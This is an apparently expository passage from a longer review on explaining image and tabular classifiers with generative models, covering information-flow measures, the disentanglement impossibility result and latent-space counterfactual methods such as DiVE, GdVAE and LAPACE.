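$$I(U\to V)=\int p(u)\int p(v\mid do(u))\,\log\frac{p(v\mid do(u))}{\int p(u')\,p(v\mid do(u'))\,du'}\,dv\,du$$

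The expression $do(u)$ means that someone sets $U$ to $u$, regardless of what would normally determine it. Replacing $p(v\mid do(u))$ with $p(v\mid u)$ gives ordinary mutual information. In the copying example, $V$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability whichever value $U$ is set to, so the flow is zero. As *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) explains, an intervention cuts $U$ off from its own causes, which removes any association due to a common cause.

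For the VAE's factors, the two quantities coincide if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are independent. Leaving out decoder noise, the two distributions of $Y$ are

$$p(y\mid do(\alpha))=\int p\big(y\mid g(\alpha,\beta)\big)\,p(\beta)\,d\beta$$

$$p(y\mid \alpha)=\int p\big(y\mid g(\alpha,\beta)\big)\,p(\beta\mid\alpha)\,d\beta$$

Information flow and mutual information differ only in how they weight the values of $\beta$. Setting $\alpha$ by hand leaves the distribution of $\beta$ unchanged, while observing $\alpha$ might change it. If the factors are independent, $p(\beta\mid\alpha)=p(\beta)$, so information flow reduces to mutual information. The standard Gaussian prior makes its coordinates independent, so a program can measure influence by drawing codes from the prior.

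O'Shaughnessy and colleagues chose this measure because simpler ones, such as the average causal effect, detect only changes in averages or variances. But their measure can miss a real effect in two situations.

Mutual information can be low for a factor that matters only at rare values. Suppose the classifier switches completely from one class to another whenever a coordinate exceeds 3, which happens in about 0.1% of draws from the prior. The mutual information is then only about 0.01 nats. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) contrasts mutual information with channel capacity, the largest mutual information that any distribution of inputs could give. In this example the capacity is 0.69 nats.

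Mutual information can also miss an effect of $\alpha$ that depends on $\beta$. Suppose the output is class 1 exactly when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have the same sign. Changing the sign of $\alpha$ always flips the class, but after averaging over $\beta$ the probability of class 1 is 0.5 for every $\alpha$, so the mutual information $I(\alpha;Y)$ is zero. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also analyse a version that holds $\beta$ fixed, $I(\alpha;Y\mid\beta)$, which would be 0.69 here, but their image experiments use $I(\alpha;Y)$.

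### A linear classifier

In the simplest case, the data form a round Gaussian cloud in two dimensions and the classifier has a straight boundary:

$$p(Y=1\mid x)=\Phi(a^\top x)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $a$ is the boundary normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The decoder is linear, $x=w_\alpha\alpha+w_\beta\beta$, with one causal factor and one other. Let $a$, $w_\alpha$ and $w_\beta$ all have length 1, with $w_\alpha$ perpendicular to $w_\beta$, and let there be no decoder noise. If $\theta$ is the angle between $w_\alpha$ and $a$, the formula in the paper's proof becomes

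$$p(Y=1\mid\alpha)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha\cos\theta}{\sqrt{1+\sin^2\theta}}\right)$$

The numerator is the distance that $\alpha$ moves the input across the boundary. The term $\sin^2\theta$ comes from $\beta$, which also moves the input across the boundary when the directions are not aligned. This movement obscures the effect of $\alpha$.

| Angle between factor and normal | Class probability at $\alpha=1$ | $I(\alpha;Y)$ in nats |
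|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| 45° | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| 90° | 0.50 | 0 |

Any perpendicular pair of unit directions fits a round cloud of data equally well, so the best pair depends only on the mutual information. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prove that the aligned solution is best for every positive $\lambda$. Real data are rarely this round, so the data-fit term can favour other directions.

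Even the aligned factor reaches only 0.19 of a possible 0.69 nats, because this classifier is uncertain about many inputs. The factor still captures everything the classifier does, since $\beta$ has no effect at 0°. Low mutual information can therefore come from an uncertain classifier as well as from a poor explanation.

### What the data-fit weight does

The second example shows why $\lambda$ matters. This classifier assigns class 1 only when two conditions hold together:

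$$p(Y=1\mid x)=\sigma(a_1^\top x)\,\sigma(a_2^\top x)$$

Here $\sigma$ again rises from 0 to 1, and $a_1$ points right and $a_2$ points up, so class 1 occupies the upper right quarter of the plane. The decoder has only two factors, both causal.

With a very sharp classifier and no noise, the mutual information is simple to calculate. If the factor directions are perpendicular, the generated inputs fill the plane and a quarter of them belong to class 1. The two factors determine the class completely, so $I(\alpha;Y)=H(Y)=0.56$ nats. If both directions point to the upper right instead, all generated inputs lie on one diagonal line and half belong to class 1, so the mutual information rises to 0.69 nats.

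So the decoder that misrepresents the data scores higher on the causal term. Its sweeps would show a single change from lower left to upper right. A user would never see an input that meets only one condition, and so could not learn that the classifier requires both. When O'Shaughnessy and colleagues varied the weight $\lambda$, the two directions were both close to the diagonal at a small value and closer to perpendicular to each other at a larger one.

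### Choosing the number of factors and the weight

Their procedure treats the problem as maximising influence without letting the data fit get much worse:

1. Train with the data-fit term alone and no causal factors. Add coordinates to $\beta$ until the fit stops improving.
2. Turn one coordinate of $\beta$ into a causal factor, so that $K$ rises by one and $L$ falls by one.
3. Raise $\lambda$ until the data fit is close to its value from step 1.
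4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the mutual information stops rising, and keep the settings from just before it levelled off.

The lower bound matters even with the small weights selected, because its range is much larger than that of the mutual information, which cannot exceed 0.69 with two classes. At $\lambda=0.05$, improving the lower bound by 10 nats adds 0.5 to the objective, nearly as much as a perfect causal factor would.

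The procedure requires a good deal of judgement. Verhoeven, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Replication Study of 'Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers'*, found no code for it and had to define "plateau" and "approaches" themselves. They counted the fit as recovered once it came within 5% of the target, started $\lambda$ at 0.001, and multiplied it by about 3.2 at each increase. For the classifier of 3s and 8s, this gave one causal factor, nine others and $\lambda=0.001$, compared with one, seven and 0.05 in the original settings. The explanations hardly differed, which suggests that the exact weight matters little on this easy task.

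### Estimating the mutual information during training

No formula gives $I(\alpha;Y)$ for a neural decoder and classifier, so the program estimates it afresh at every training step:

1. Draw 100 values of $\alpha$ from the prior.
2. For each one, draw 25 values of $\beta$.
3. Decode all 2,500 codes and run the classifier on the results.
4. For each $\alpha$, average the class probabilities over its 25 inputs. This estimates $p(y\mid\alpha)$.
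5. Average over all the values of $\alpha$ to estimate $p(y)$.
6. Subtract the average entropy of the 100 distributions from step 4 from the entropy of the distribution in step 5.

Gradients flow back through the classifier to the decoder. Training decodes 20 million images over the 8,000 steps that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used.

Small samples slightly overstate the influence. If $\alpha$ has no effect and two classes are equally likely, 25 confident classifications can't split evenly, so the estimate is about 0.02 nats instead of zero. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues drew 2,500 values of $\alpha$ and 500 of $\beta$ for their simulations with linear decoders. Samples this large would also suit a final measurement on a trained VAE, which only has to be computed once.

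In the replication by Verhoeven and colleagues, training took 34 minutes for the digits 3 and 8, compared with 5 minutes for an ordinary VAE of the same design. Across three image tasks, training was slower by a factor of 4.7 to 6.4. These tests used small networks on 28 × 28 images. A NeurIPS reviewer of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' paper pointed out that a large classifier for photographs might need a generator of similar capacity, and every training step would then run both networks thousands of times.

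### Digits and clothes

The 2020 experiments began with a small convolutional network that told MNIST 3s from 8s with 99.6% accuracy. The selection procedure gave one causal factor and seven others. Sweeping the causal factor opened or closed the loops that distinguish the two digits, and the classifier's output changed with them. Sweeping the others changed features such as thickness and slant but not the output.

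A second model used two causal and two noncausal factors to explain a classifier of 1s, 4s and 9s. A fine-grained sweep of one causal factor showed the left branch of a 4 curving over until it completed the loop of a 9, while the stem stayed in place. A user can learn far more from this than from a coarse sweep that jumps from a clear 4 to a clear 9.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues compared their digit sweeps with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that matter to a classification. A saliency map cannot separate the shape of a loop from the thickness of its stroke, because both involve the same pixels. The comparison was purely visual, and a referee objected that the two kinds of explanation are too different to compare this way.

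The quantitative tests used the t-shirt, dress and coat classes of Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing. These classes are harder to tell apart, and the classifier's accuracy was 95.2%. The VAE had two causal factors and four others, with $\lambda=0.05$.

One test measured the information flow from each factor to the output. The flow was large for both causal factors and small for the other four.

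The other test removed one factor at a time. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues encoded each validation image, replaced one latent coordinate with a random draw from the prior, decoded the image and ran the classifier on it. They also measured accuracy on reconstructions with no coordinate replaced, so that they would not mistake reconstruction error for an effect of the removal. Replacing a causal factor lowered the accuracy substantially, while replacing any other factor hardly changed it.

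These results confirm that training separated the two groups of factors. They are weaker evidence that the explanation is good, because training maximised almost the same quantity that they measure. The removal test also measures agreement with the true labels, although the aim is to explain the classifier. Counting how often the classifier's prediction changes would fit that aim better.

The two tests also rank $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ differently. A referee of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues noticed that $\alpha_2$ had the larger information flow, yet removing it reduced accuracy less than removing $\alpha_1$. One possible reason is that the flow test draws every coordinate from the prior, while the removal test keeps the other coordinates of real images. In the regions of latent space where real images cluster, a factor can affect the class more or less than it does under the prior.

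Verhoeven and colleagues reproduced the main image results in 2021 with their own code and found the same separation when they ran both tests on the digits. Their attempt to extend the method to text failed. They used film reviews, a sentiment classifier with 84% accuracy and a VAE that generated sentences. Each model worked separately, but when they trained the VAE further with the causal term, that term stopped improving within three passes through the data. They doubted that the method, as it stood, would work beyond small datasets and simple classifiers.

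### Predicting the classifier from the causal factors

The mutual information also limits how often someone who knows only $\alpha$ would mispredict the classifier. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues call this a certificate and propose it as a check that the VAE is large enough. (They also show that a VAE with 8 filters per layer gives visibly worse explanations than one with 64.)

The uncertainty that remains once $\alpha$ is known is

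$$H(Y\mid\alpha)=H(Y)-I(\alpha;Y)\le\log M-I(\alpha;Y)$$

where $M$ is the number of classes and $\log M$ is the largest possible entropy. For the clothing classifier, $\log 3$ is 1.10 nats and the mutual information reached 1.03. The difference, before rounding, is 0.069 nats, or 0.099 bits. Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, list a known inequality that turns this into an error rate: the best possible guess is wrong with a probability of at most half the remaining entropy in bits. Half of 0.099 is about 0.05, so guessing the likeliest class from the two causal factors fails at most 5% of the time. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues conclude that the causal factors explain at least 95% of the classifier's behaviour.

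The same subtraction shows that once $\alpha$ is known, the four other factors, $\beta$, can add at most the remaining 0.069 nats of information about the output. As a referee pointed out, nothing guarantees that $\beta$ has no effect outside the linear Gaussian case, but a high measured value of $I(\alpha;Y)$ does guarantee that the effect is small on average.

Both limits cover codes drawn from the prior and the inputs that the decoder makes from them, but not the real photographs of clothing that the classifier will receive. If the VAE has never learned to generate a certain style of coat, the calculation leaves out the classifier's behaviour on that style. For the classifier with two conditions, when both factors point along the diagonal, they predict every generated class correctly and the certificate allows no error, even though the decoder leaves out most of the plane. To measure the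 error on real data, a user can encode held-out inputs, predict the classifier's output from $\alpha$ alone and count the mistakes.

A weak certificate is also hard to interpret. For the aligned factor in the linear example, the remaining entropy is 0.5 nats, or 0.72 bits, and the bound is 36%. The actual error is 25%, all of it from the classifier's own uncertainty, so a larger VAE could not reduce it.

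### What the word "causal" covers

The method intervenes by setting a latent coordinate, decoding the code and running the classifier on the result. The effect on the classifier is real, because a different input produced a different output.

We can't infer causes in the world from a latent factor's effect on the classifier's output. Suppose a VAE trained on loan records has a causal factor that raises income and credit score together, and the classifier approves more applicants as the factor increases. The classifier responds to the combination, but we can't tell from this whether a higher income would improve anyone's credit score, or even which of the two columns the classifier uses.

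Referees disputed the causal framing of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' paper. One argued that it was unnecessary because nothing in the model influences $\alpha$ or $\beta$. The one-step proof above supports this. Another argued that a measure of association can never measure causation, which is too strong. The program draws $\alpha$ at random and independently of $\beta$, much as a randomised trial assigns patients to treatments, and in such a trial the association does measure the effect. The meta-review leaned towards acceptance but maintained that causality was not really needed. In the published paper, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues acknowledge that mutual information is in general a measure of correlation, and that the causal reading depends on their modelling choices.

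The most important of those choices is independence. It holds exactly for codes drawn from the prior, but the codes of real data follow the aggregate posterior, which can differ from the prior. Suppose the 8s in a dataset have thicker strokes than the 3s, and the classifier looks only at the loops. Among encoded images, the thickness coordinate will then predict the classifier's answer, even though changing that coordinate before decoding doesn't change the answer. Mutual information estimated from encoded images, instead of from the prior, will therefore wrongly suggest that thickness influences the classifier.

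Drawing from the prior avoids this mistake but can give weight to combinations that real data seldom contain. *Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation* (Tran, Akimoto and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this problem with the letter E. Its middle and bottom strokes tend to occur together, so a model that treats them as independent will misjudge their effect on real letters. The researchers tested this on their VAE, which has on/off switches for parts of an image. When they estimated mutual information by assuming the switches were independent, some training runs scored high even though flipping the switches on actual images rarely changed the class. The scores matched the measured effects better when they estimated how often the combinations of switches occur in the encoded data. This allows the switches to depend on one another, but they remain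 independent of the other latent coordinates, so information flow still equals mutual information for the whole group.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also acknowledge that an explanation covers only the aspects that vary in the data used to train the VAE. It comes from neural networks that are themselves hard to understand, so it can be deceptively incomplete or give false assurance that a classifier is fair. They call for research on how people understand such explanations and for ways to make the factors easier to interpret.

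### Factors that a person can name

A sweep shows what a factor does, but the user still has to describe the effect in words. One referee thought the causal factors were too coarse to name. Tran and colleagues found evidence for this when they applied the 2020 method to a classifier of the letters A to F. They used ten latent coordinates, three of them causal. The most influential factor affected the bottom, middle and right strokes together, and lowering it turned one D into a B and another D into a C.

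This can happen because the mutual information in the objective treats the causal factors as a group, so rotating them among themselves and adjusting the decoder to match leaves $I(\alpha;Y)$ unchanged. The causal term therefore does not favour one stroke per factor, and training without labels is not guaranteed in general to produce this separation.

Tran and colleagues use switches to build more structure into the model. Each switch turns a part of the image on or off, and a separate coordinate controls how that part looks. With three switches, the model learned the bottom, middle and right strokes of the letters. Tran and colleagues could then explain an E by comparing it with similar letters. Without the bottom stroke it would be an F, without the middle stroke a C, and with a right stroke a B.

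Influence on the output alone was not enough to produce such switches. Without an added penalty, one switch replaced the digits 4, 7 and 9 with a 1, which changes the output greatly without explaining it. The penalty favours switches that change few pixels and either only add ink or only remove it. This works for letters and digits, but someone has to devise a suitable rule for each new kind of data.

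Another approach starts from labelled attributes. *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (2022) assumes an explicit causal model in which labelled and unobserved attributes determine the latent code. The method changes a labelled attribute, generates the corresponding image, and uses the classifier's outputs to score how necessary and how sufficient the attribute is for a given output. Each score refers to a named attribute, but the method can't score attributes that nobody has labelled.

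### When something else affects the output

Information flow and mutual information differ again when the classifier receives an input that the latent factors do not control. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem in *OrphicX* with graph neural networks, which classify objects such as molecules from their atoms and bonds. Their VAE generates the bonds, but the classifier receives the atoms' attributes directly. These attributes are also related to which bonds occur, so they act as a common cause of the latent code and the output.

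Lin and colleagues correct for this with the standard backdoor adjustment:

$$p(y\mid do(\alpha))=\sum_{v}p(y\mid\alpha,v)\,p(v)$$

Here $v$ stands for the atoms' attributes. The adjustment weights each $v$ by how often it occurs overall, rather than by how often it occurs with that particular $\alpha$, as ordinary conditioning would. This keeps the sum from mixing the effect of the bonds with the effect of the atoms that usually accompany them. In practice, the program combines latent codes with attributes from other graphs in the dataset. The adjustment requires knowing the common cause and observing it, which is possible here because the attributes are part of the classifier's input.

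This kind of adjustment is not enough to support claims about causes in the world. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (2026) generates counterfactual images from separate common and class-specific factors. It states that neither its method nor other recent ones can discover causal structure without strong assumptions, and that observational data of a single type generally cannot reveal it. The review *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) describes data that could help, such as images of the same scene after someone moved an object, or measurements of cells after a drug treatment. Even with such data, researchers usually do not know which latent variable the intervention changed or how many latent variables there are.

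## Getting separate factors or separate classes in the latent space

Someone who sweeps one latent coordinate and gives it a name, such as "slant", assumes that the latent space is disentangled. A search that only returns a changed input doesn't need this assumption.

### What a search needs and what a sweep needs

REVISE, Latent-CF, CLUE and C-CHVAE change the whole code at once, and nobody has to interpret the individual coordinates. Suppose someone rotates the latent space and adjusts the encoder and decoder to match. Plain gradient descent then follows the rotated version of the same path and decodes the same images. The ball in δ-CLUE also admits the same images, because rotation preserves distance. (Adam scales its steps separately for each coordinate, so its path could differ somewhat.)

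Sweeping a coordinate gives different images after the latent space is rotated, because the coordinate now points in a new direction. Rotation also affects methods that count, rank or switch off coordinates. For example, a penalty on the sum of absolute changes is 1 for a unit step along one axis, but 1.41 for the same step after a 45-degree rotation.

### Rotating a Gaussian

The simplest case comes from Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*. Suppose a VAE has two coordinates with a standard Gaussian prior, where $z_1$ controls the slant of a digit and $z_2$ the thickness of its strokes. Define

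$$z_1'=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}\qquad\qquad z_2'=\frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}$$

The new coordinates are also independent standard Gaussians. A new decoder that undoes the rotation and then applies the old decoder generates the same images with the same probabilities. But raising $z_1'$ by 1 raises both slant and thickness by 0.71. No amount of unlabelled data can show which pair of coordinates is right.

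Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a general version in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. If the prior has at least two coordinates, all independent, then infinitely many one-to-one maps of the latent space leave the prior unchanged while making every new coordinate depend on every old one. This holds even for priors that a rotation would change, such as a uniform distribution on a square. So a method that uses only unlabelled data and separates the factors of one model must mix the factors of another model that generates the same data.

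The theorem covers arbitrary data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that real data may have structure that the theorem does not account for, and that training may favour some solutions over others.

An ordinary VAE does have such a preference, because its encoder gives each coordinate a separate standard deviation and cannot represent correlations between coordinates. Suppose an image determines the slant to within 0.1 and the thickness to within 0.5, with Gaussian uncertainty in both. After the rotation, the two uncertainties have a correlation of 0.92. Using the best uncorrelated approximation lowers the training bound by about 0.96 nats per image, so training favours the original coordinates. If the image determines both factors equally precisely, the bound is the same at every angle, so the objective does not separate slant from thickness.

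### Twelve thousand trained models

Locatello and colleagues also tested how well VAEs separate factors in practice. They used six VAE variants that add penalties meant to encourage disentanglement, mostly by making the coordinates of the codes independent. They trained the variants on seven image datasets with known factors, using six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds for each.

The choice of variant explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Variant and penalty strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed, and a run with a good seed and a poor setting often scored higher than one with a bad seed and a good setting.

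They also could not find the good runs without labels. Reconstruction error, the KL term and the training bound showed no consistent relation to disentanglement. Settings chosen on one dataset did at least as well as a random choice on another dataset in only 59% of trials, even with the same disentanglement score. When the disentanglement score was also different, this fell to 55%.

Without labelled factors, a user can't tell from the training loss whether sweeping a coordinate changes one factor or several. Training a few VAEs with different seeds and comparing their sweeps is a useful check. If the sweeps disagree, the names given to the coordinates are unreliable, but agreement doesn't prove the names are right.

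The study also found that the penalties made the sampled codes uncorrelated, but with most variants the encoder's means became more correlated as the penalty grew. This directly affects explanations, because latent searches usually start from those means, and users usually read an input's factor values from them too.

### Extra information that fixes the coordinates

Khemakhem and colleagues replace the fixed prior with one that depends on a second observed variable $u$, such as a time index or a class label:

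$$p(z\mid u)=\prod_i p(z_i\mid u)$$

The coordinates are independent for any given $u$, but their distributions change with $u$. Suppose the variances are 1 and 4 at one value of $u$, and 4 and 1 at another. A 45-degree rotation would make the coordinates correlated at both values, so the model could no longer fit the data with independent coordinates.

Their theorem requires a one-to-one decoder and at least $nk+1$ values of $u$ with sufficiently different effects, where $n$ is the number of latent coordinates and $k$ is how many numbers $u$ controls in each coordinate's distribution. Under some further smoothness conditions, the coordinates are then identifiable up to their order and a separate, possibly nonlinear rescaling of each.

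If $u$ changes both the mean and the variance, $k$ is 2, and a VAE with 20 coordinates needs 41 values of $u$. Ten digit classes are enough for only four coordinates. Two classes are too few even for one, so a bank's labels of "approved" and "refused" do not meet the condition. Rotation also remains possible if $u$ only shifts the means of Gaussians whose variances stay fixed.

In a simulation with five true factors and 40 values of $u$, their model recovered the factors with an average correlation above 0.95. An ordinary VAE and two disentangling variants failed to recover them. The original paper also claimed to extend the theorem to discrete data, but Khemakhem and colleagues later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim, so the theorem does not cover the categorical columns of a loan table.

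### Restricting the decoder instead

More recent work looks for identifiable factors without a second variable. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) defines factors by how they act on the observations, not by their statistical independence. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, require each factor to change the data in a direction perpendicular to the others:

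$$\left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_i}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}=0\qquad\text{for } i\neq j$$

This makes the pull-back metric $J^\top J$ diagonal. They prove that, under some technical conditions, the factors are identifiable without labels, even if they are correlated in the data, as hair length and gender are.

Correlated factors also need to be able to occur in every combination. One can describe a ball's position on a field by its distances along the two sides, or by its distance and angle from the centre. Both descriptions satisfy the equation above, but on a rectangular field the greatest distances from the centre occur only toward the corners, so some combinations of distance and angle are impossible. The condition therefore favours the description that uses distances along the sides.

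This is compatible with the impossibility result, although Simon and colleagues present it as a challenge. Locatello and colleagues proved that separation requires assumptions about the model and the data, and one such assumption is that the effects are perpendicular.

A standard VAE does not meet all the conditions, because the proof for independent factors allows at most one Gaussian factor and a standard VAE's prior is Gaussian in every coordinate. The limit is needed because, in a linear decoder for example, two Gaussian coordinates that change the image equally strongly in perpendicular directions keep their directions perpendicular after any rotation.

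The assumption may also fail for photographs. Ageing and smiling both change the pixels around the mouth, so their effects need not be perpendicular. Whether they are perpendicular also depends on how one measures differences between images, as geodesic distance does.

### Separating what matters to the classifier

Explaining a classifier doesn't always require a meaning for every latent coordinate. It may be enough to split the code into a part that affects the output and a part that does not, as O'Shaughnessy and colleagues do with $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Rotating the coordinates within either part preserves this split. Running the classifier on the training inputs also provides labels for learning the split, whereas the impossibility theorem assumes that no such labels exist.

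*Counterfactual Explanation for Regression via Disentanglement in Latent Space* (Zhao, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2023) uses this idea to explain an existing regression model, whose output is a number. The encoder produces a code $z_u$ that should contain everything except the model's prediction $\hat y$. During training, a second network learns to predict $\hat y$ from $z_u$, and the encoder learns to make it fail. The decoder rebuilds the input from $z_u$ and $\hat y$, while a third network pushes the decoder's output to look real.

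To explain an input, the program keeps $z_u$ fixed and moves only the prediction toward the target $\hat y_t$:

$$\hat y_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\hat y+\alpha\,\hat y_t$$

The method decodes $(z_u,\hat y_\alpha)$ for a series of values of $\alpha$ and runs the regression model on each result. It needs no optimisation. In one example, the regression model estimates the rotation of a handwritten digit, and the decoded digits turn from 0 to 45 degrees while keeping their style.

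Making $z_u$ independent of $\hat y$ does not guarantee that a digit's style stays the same when $\hat y$ changes. Suppose $z_u$ is a standard Gaussian in two dimensions, and the encoder rotates it by an angle that depends on $\hat y$. The result is still a standard Gaussian for every $\hat y$, so the second network cannot predict $\hat y$ from it. The decoder receives $\hat y$ and can undo the rotation, so reconstruction is just as good. But if the program holds the rotated code fixed and changes $\hat y$, the style changes too. This is a milder form of the ambiguity in the earlier rotation example. The only protection is that networks may tend to learn simpler codes, so a user should check in the decoded series that the style stays the same.

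### DiVE: several explanations from separate coordinates

DiVE depends much more on disentangled coordinates. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (Rodríguez, Caccia et al., 2021) introduced it to find unexpected weaknesses in an existing image classifier. Earlier methods tend to explain a smile classifier by adding or removing a smile, which reveals little. DiVE is meant to show whether anything else, such as hair colour, also changes the classifier's answer.

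They use a β-TCVAE, a VAE with an extra penalty on dependence between the coordinates of the encoded data. For one input with code $z$, they search for several changes $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_n$ at once, minimising

$$\sum_i\Big[\ell\big(f(g(z+\epsilon_i)),\tilde y\big)+\lambda\big(\lVert x-g(z+\epsilon_i)\rVert_1+\gamma\lVert\epsilon_i\rVert_1\big)\Big]+a\sqrt{\sum_{i\neq j}\cos^2(\epsilon_i,\epsilon_j)}$$

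where $\tilde y$ is the target output and $\lambda$, $\gamma$ and $a$ are weights. The term $\lVert\epsilon_i\rVert_1$ favours changing few coordinates. The last term is zero when all the changes are perpendicular, so it discourages near-copies. (The printed formula for $\ell$, the cross-entropy, lacks its minus sign.)

To avoid obvious answers, one version measures how strongly each pair of coordinates jointly affects the classifier, groups the coordinates accordingly, and restricts each explanation to one group. If the coordinates are entangled, hair colour may be spread over several groups, so that no single explanation isolates it.

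Their main test counts an explanation as non-trivial if the classifier changes its answer while a separate, more broadly trained network still sees the original class. These are the results for a classifier of young faces:

| Method | Non-trivial explanations | Facial attributes changed |
|---|---|---|
| xGEM with DiVE's network design | 19% | 6.9 |
| The same, with a β-TCVAE | 35% | 6.7 |
| DiVE | 44% | 4.8 |
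| DiVE with grouped coordinates | 51% | 4.6 |

The first two rows show that the disentangling VAE nearly doubled the share of non-trivial explanations but hardly reduced the number of attributes that changed. The larger reduction came with DiVE's other terms. The table doesn't show the spread across training runs, and the study by Locatello and colleagues suggests that another seed could change the gap between the first two rows.

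In another test, Rodríguez and colleagues trained a smile classifier on data in which men smiled and women did not. DiVE's search changed the apparent gender in 22% of cases when the target was "smiling" and in 36% when it was "not smiling". Direct estimates of the classifier's bias were 75% and 67%, so DiVE detected the bias but greatly underestimated it. For a classifier trained on unbiased data, DiVE changed the apparent gender in 10% and 7% of cases, compared with direct estimates of 4% and 0%.

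### A straight path to the centre of a class

Another group of methods arranges the latent space by class and doesn't require each coordinate to have a separate meaning. These methods find a counterfactual by moving toward the centre of the target class.

In *Counterfactual Explanation via Search in Gaussian Mixture Distributed Latent Space*, Zhao, Broelemann and Kasneci (2023) separate the predicted classes of an existing two-class classifier, using an autoencoder with two codes. The first code, $z$, follows a mixture of two Gaussians, one for each predicted class. To keep information about the prediction out of the second code, $z_u$, they train it against a second network, as in their regression method. Training also pulls each $z$ toward the mean of its predicted class and makes the two classes easy to tell apart.

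The search keeps $z_u$ fixed and moves $z$ in a straight line toward the target class's mean $\mu_1$:

$$z_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,z+\alpha\,\mu_1$$

The method stops when the classifier's probability for the decoded input is close enough to 0.5. When it turned MNIST 1s into 7s, the long stroke kept its tilt.

Zhao and colleagues report that this took 0.007 seconds per digit and succeeded for 89.5% of digits, compared with 1.57 seconds and 77.9% for Latent-CF. But these figures are not reliable, because the paper shares more results with tables for different tasks than chance could explain. In the regression paper's table for predicting car prices, 19 of the 20 entries are identical to those for MNIST in this paper, including the standard deviations. The regression paper's MNIST table also shares most of its entries with this paper's table for census data.

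Both papers also define one measure as the sum of absolute changes and another as the Euclidean distance. The sum can never be smaller than the distance, yet for one rival method they report a sum of 0.014 and a distance of 1.075. The speed advantage is still believable, because decoding a few points on a line takes much less computation than a long gradient search.

### GdVAE: a classifier that explains itself

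The methods above are post-hoc, meaning they explain an existing classifier. A self-explaining model instead uses the same parts to make its decisions and to explain them. Theobald and colleagues' latent classifier already required replacing the original classifier. *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)* (Haselhoff, Trelenberg and colleagues, 2024) goes further by building the classifier into the VAE.

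Their VAE learns a Gaussian distribution of codes for each class from labelled data. To classify an input, it compares how well the code fits each class's Gaussian and takes account of how common each class is. If two classes $c$ and $k$ have means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_k$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$, the log-odds of $c$ over $k$ are linear:

$$f(z)=w^\top z+b,\qquad w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_c-\mu_k)$$

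To reach any requested log-odds $\delta$, one moves along a direction $v$ by an exact amount:

$$z'=z+\frac{\delta-f(z)}{w^\top v}\,v$$

Haselhoff and colleagues use three directions. The direction $v=w$ gives the shortest straight-line path. The direction $v=\Sigma w$, which equals $\mu_c-\mu_k$, gives the shortest path when distances are scaled by the spread of the codes. The direction $v=\mu_k-z$ leads straight toward the centre of the other class.

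For example, let $\mu_c=(2,1)$, $\mu_k=(0,0)$, and let the two variances be 1 and 0.25. If the classes are equally common, then $w=(2,4)$ and $b=-4$. An input with code $(3,1)$ has log-odds of 6. Moving this code along each of the three directions until it reaches the decision boundary, where the odds are even, gives $(2.4,-0.2)$, $(1.5,0.25)$ and $(1.2,0.4)$. These three codes may decode to quite different images.

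The formula is exact only in latent space. To classify the decoded image, the model has to encode it again, and the new code may differ from $z'$. An extra loss during training reduces this difference but does not remove it. Haselhoff and colleagues requested probabilities from 0.05 to 0.95 and compared them with the model's actual outputs. With the scaled direction, the typical error, calculated from the mean squared errors, was about 0.09 on MNIST and 0.19 on celebrity faces, so a request for 90% could easily produce a face that the model rates at 70%.

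On the faces, the scaled direction changed the pixels less than any of the five other methods did. Moving toward the class centre matched the requested probabilities better but gave blurrier images, with an FID of 129 instead of 86.

The centres can show what the model has learned. For "smiling", the decoded centre looked female, which suggests that the classifier associates smiling with women. Its accuracy was 91.1% for women and 89.9% for men, but the figure for men varied by 1.4 points between training runs, so the gap is weak evidence that the association causes errors.

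Replacing a classifier can lower accuracy. GdVAE reached 65.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, while a conventional classifier with the same network design reached 69.0%.

### LAPACE: several centres for each class

A class may contain several distinct groups, and a single centre between them could be unrealistic. *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses several Gaussians for each class. The model, L-GMVAE, learns their centres together with the encoder and decoder. In the main tests, it had five centres per class and learned from the predictions of an existing classifier.

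The LAPACE search method draws a straight line from the input's code to every centre of the target class, decodes points along each line, and runs the classifier on them. A user can take the first point that gets the new decision, the centre itself, or a point in between. If the results must obey constraints, such as a maximum value for a feature, gradient steps correct the codes along the path.

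Jiang and colleagues tested LAPACE on four tabular datasets, explaining a random forest and a neural network for each. The classifiers assigned every decoded centre to the intended class, so every path led to a valid counterfactual. These counterfactuals resembled real records more closely than those of five other methods, although some of those methods made smaller changes to the input.

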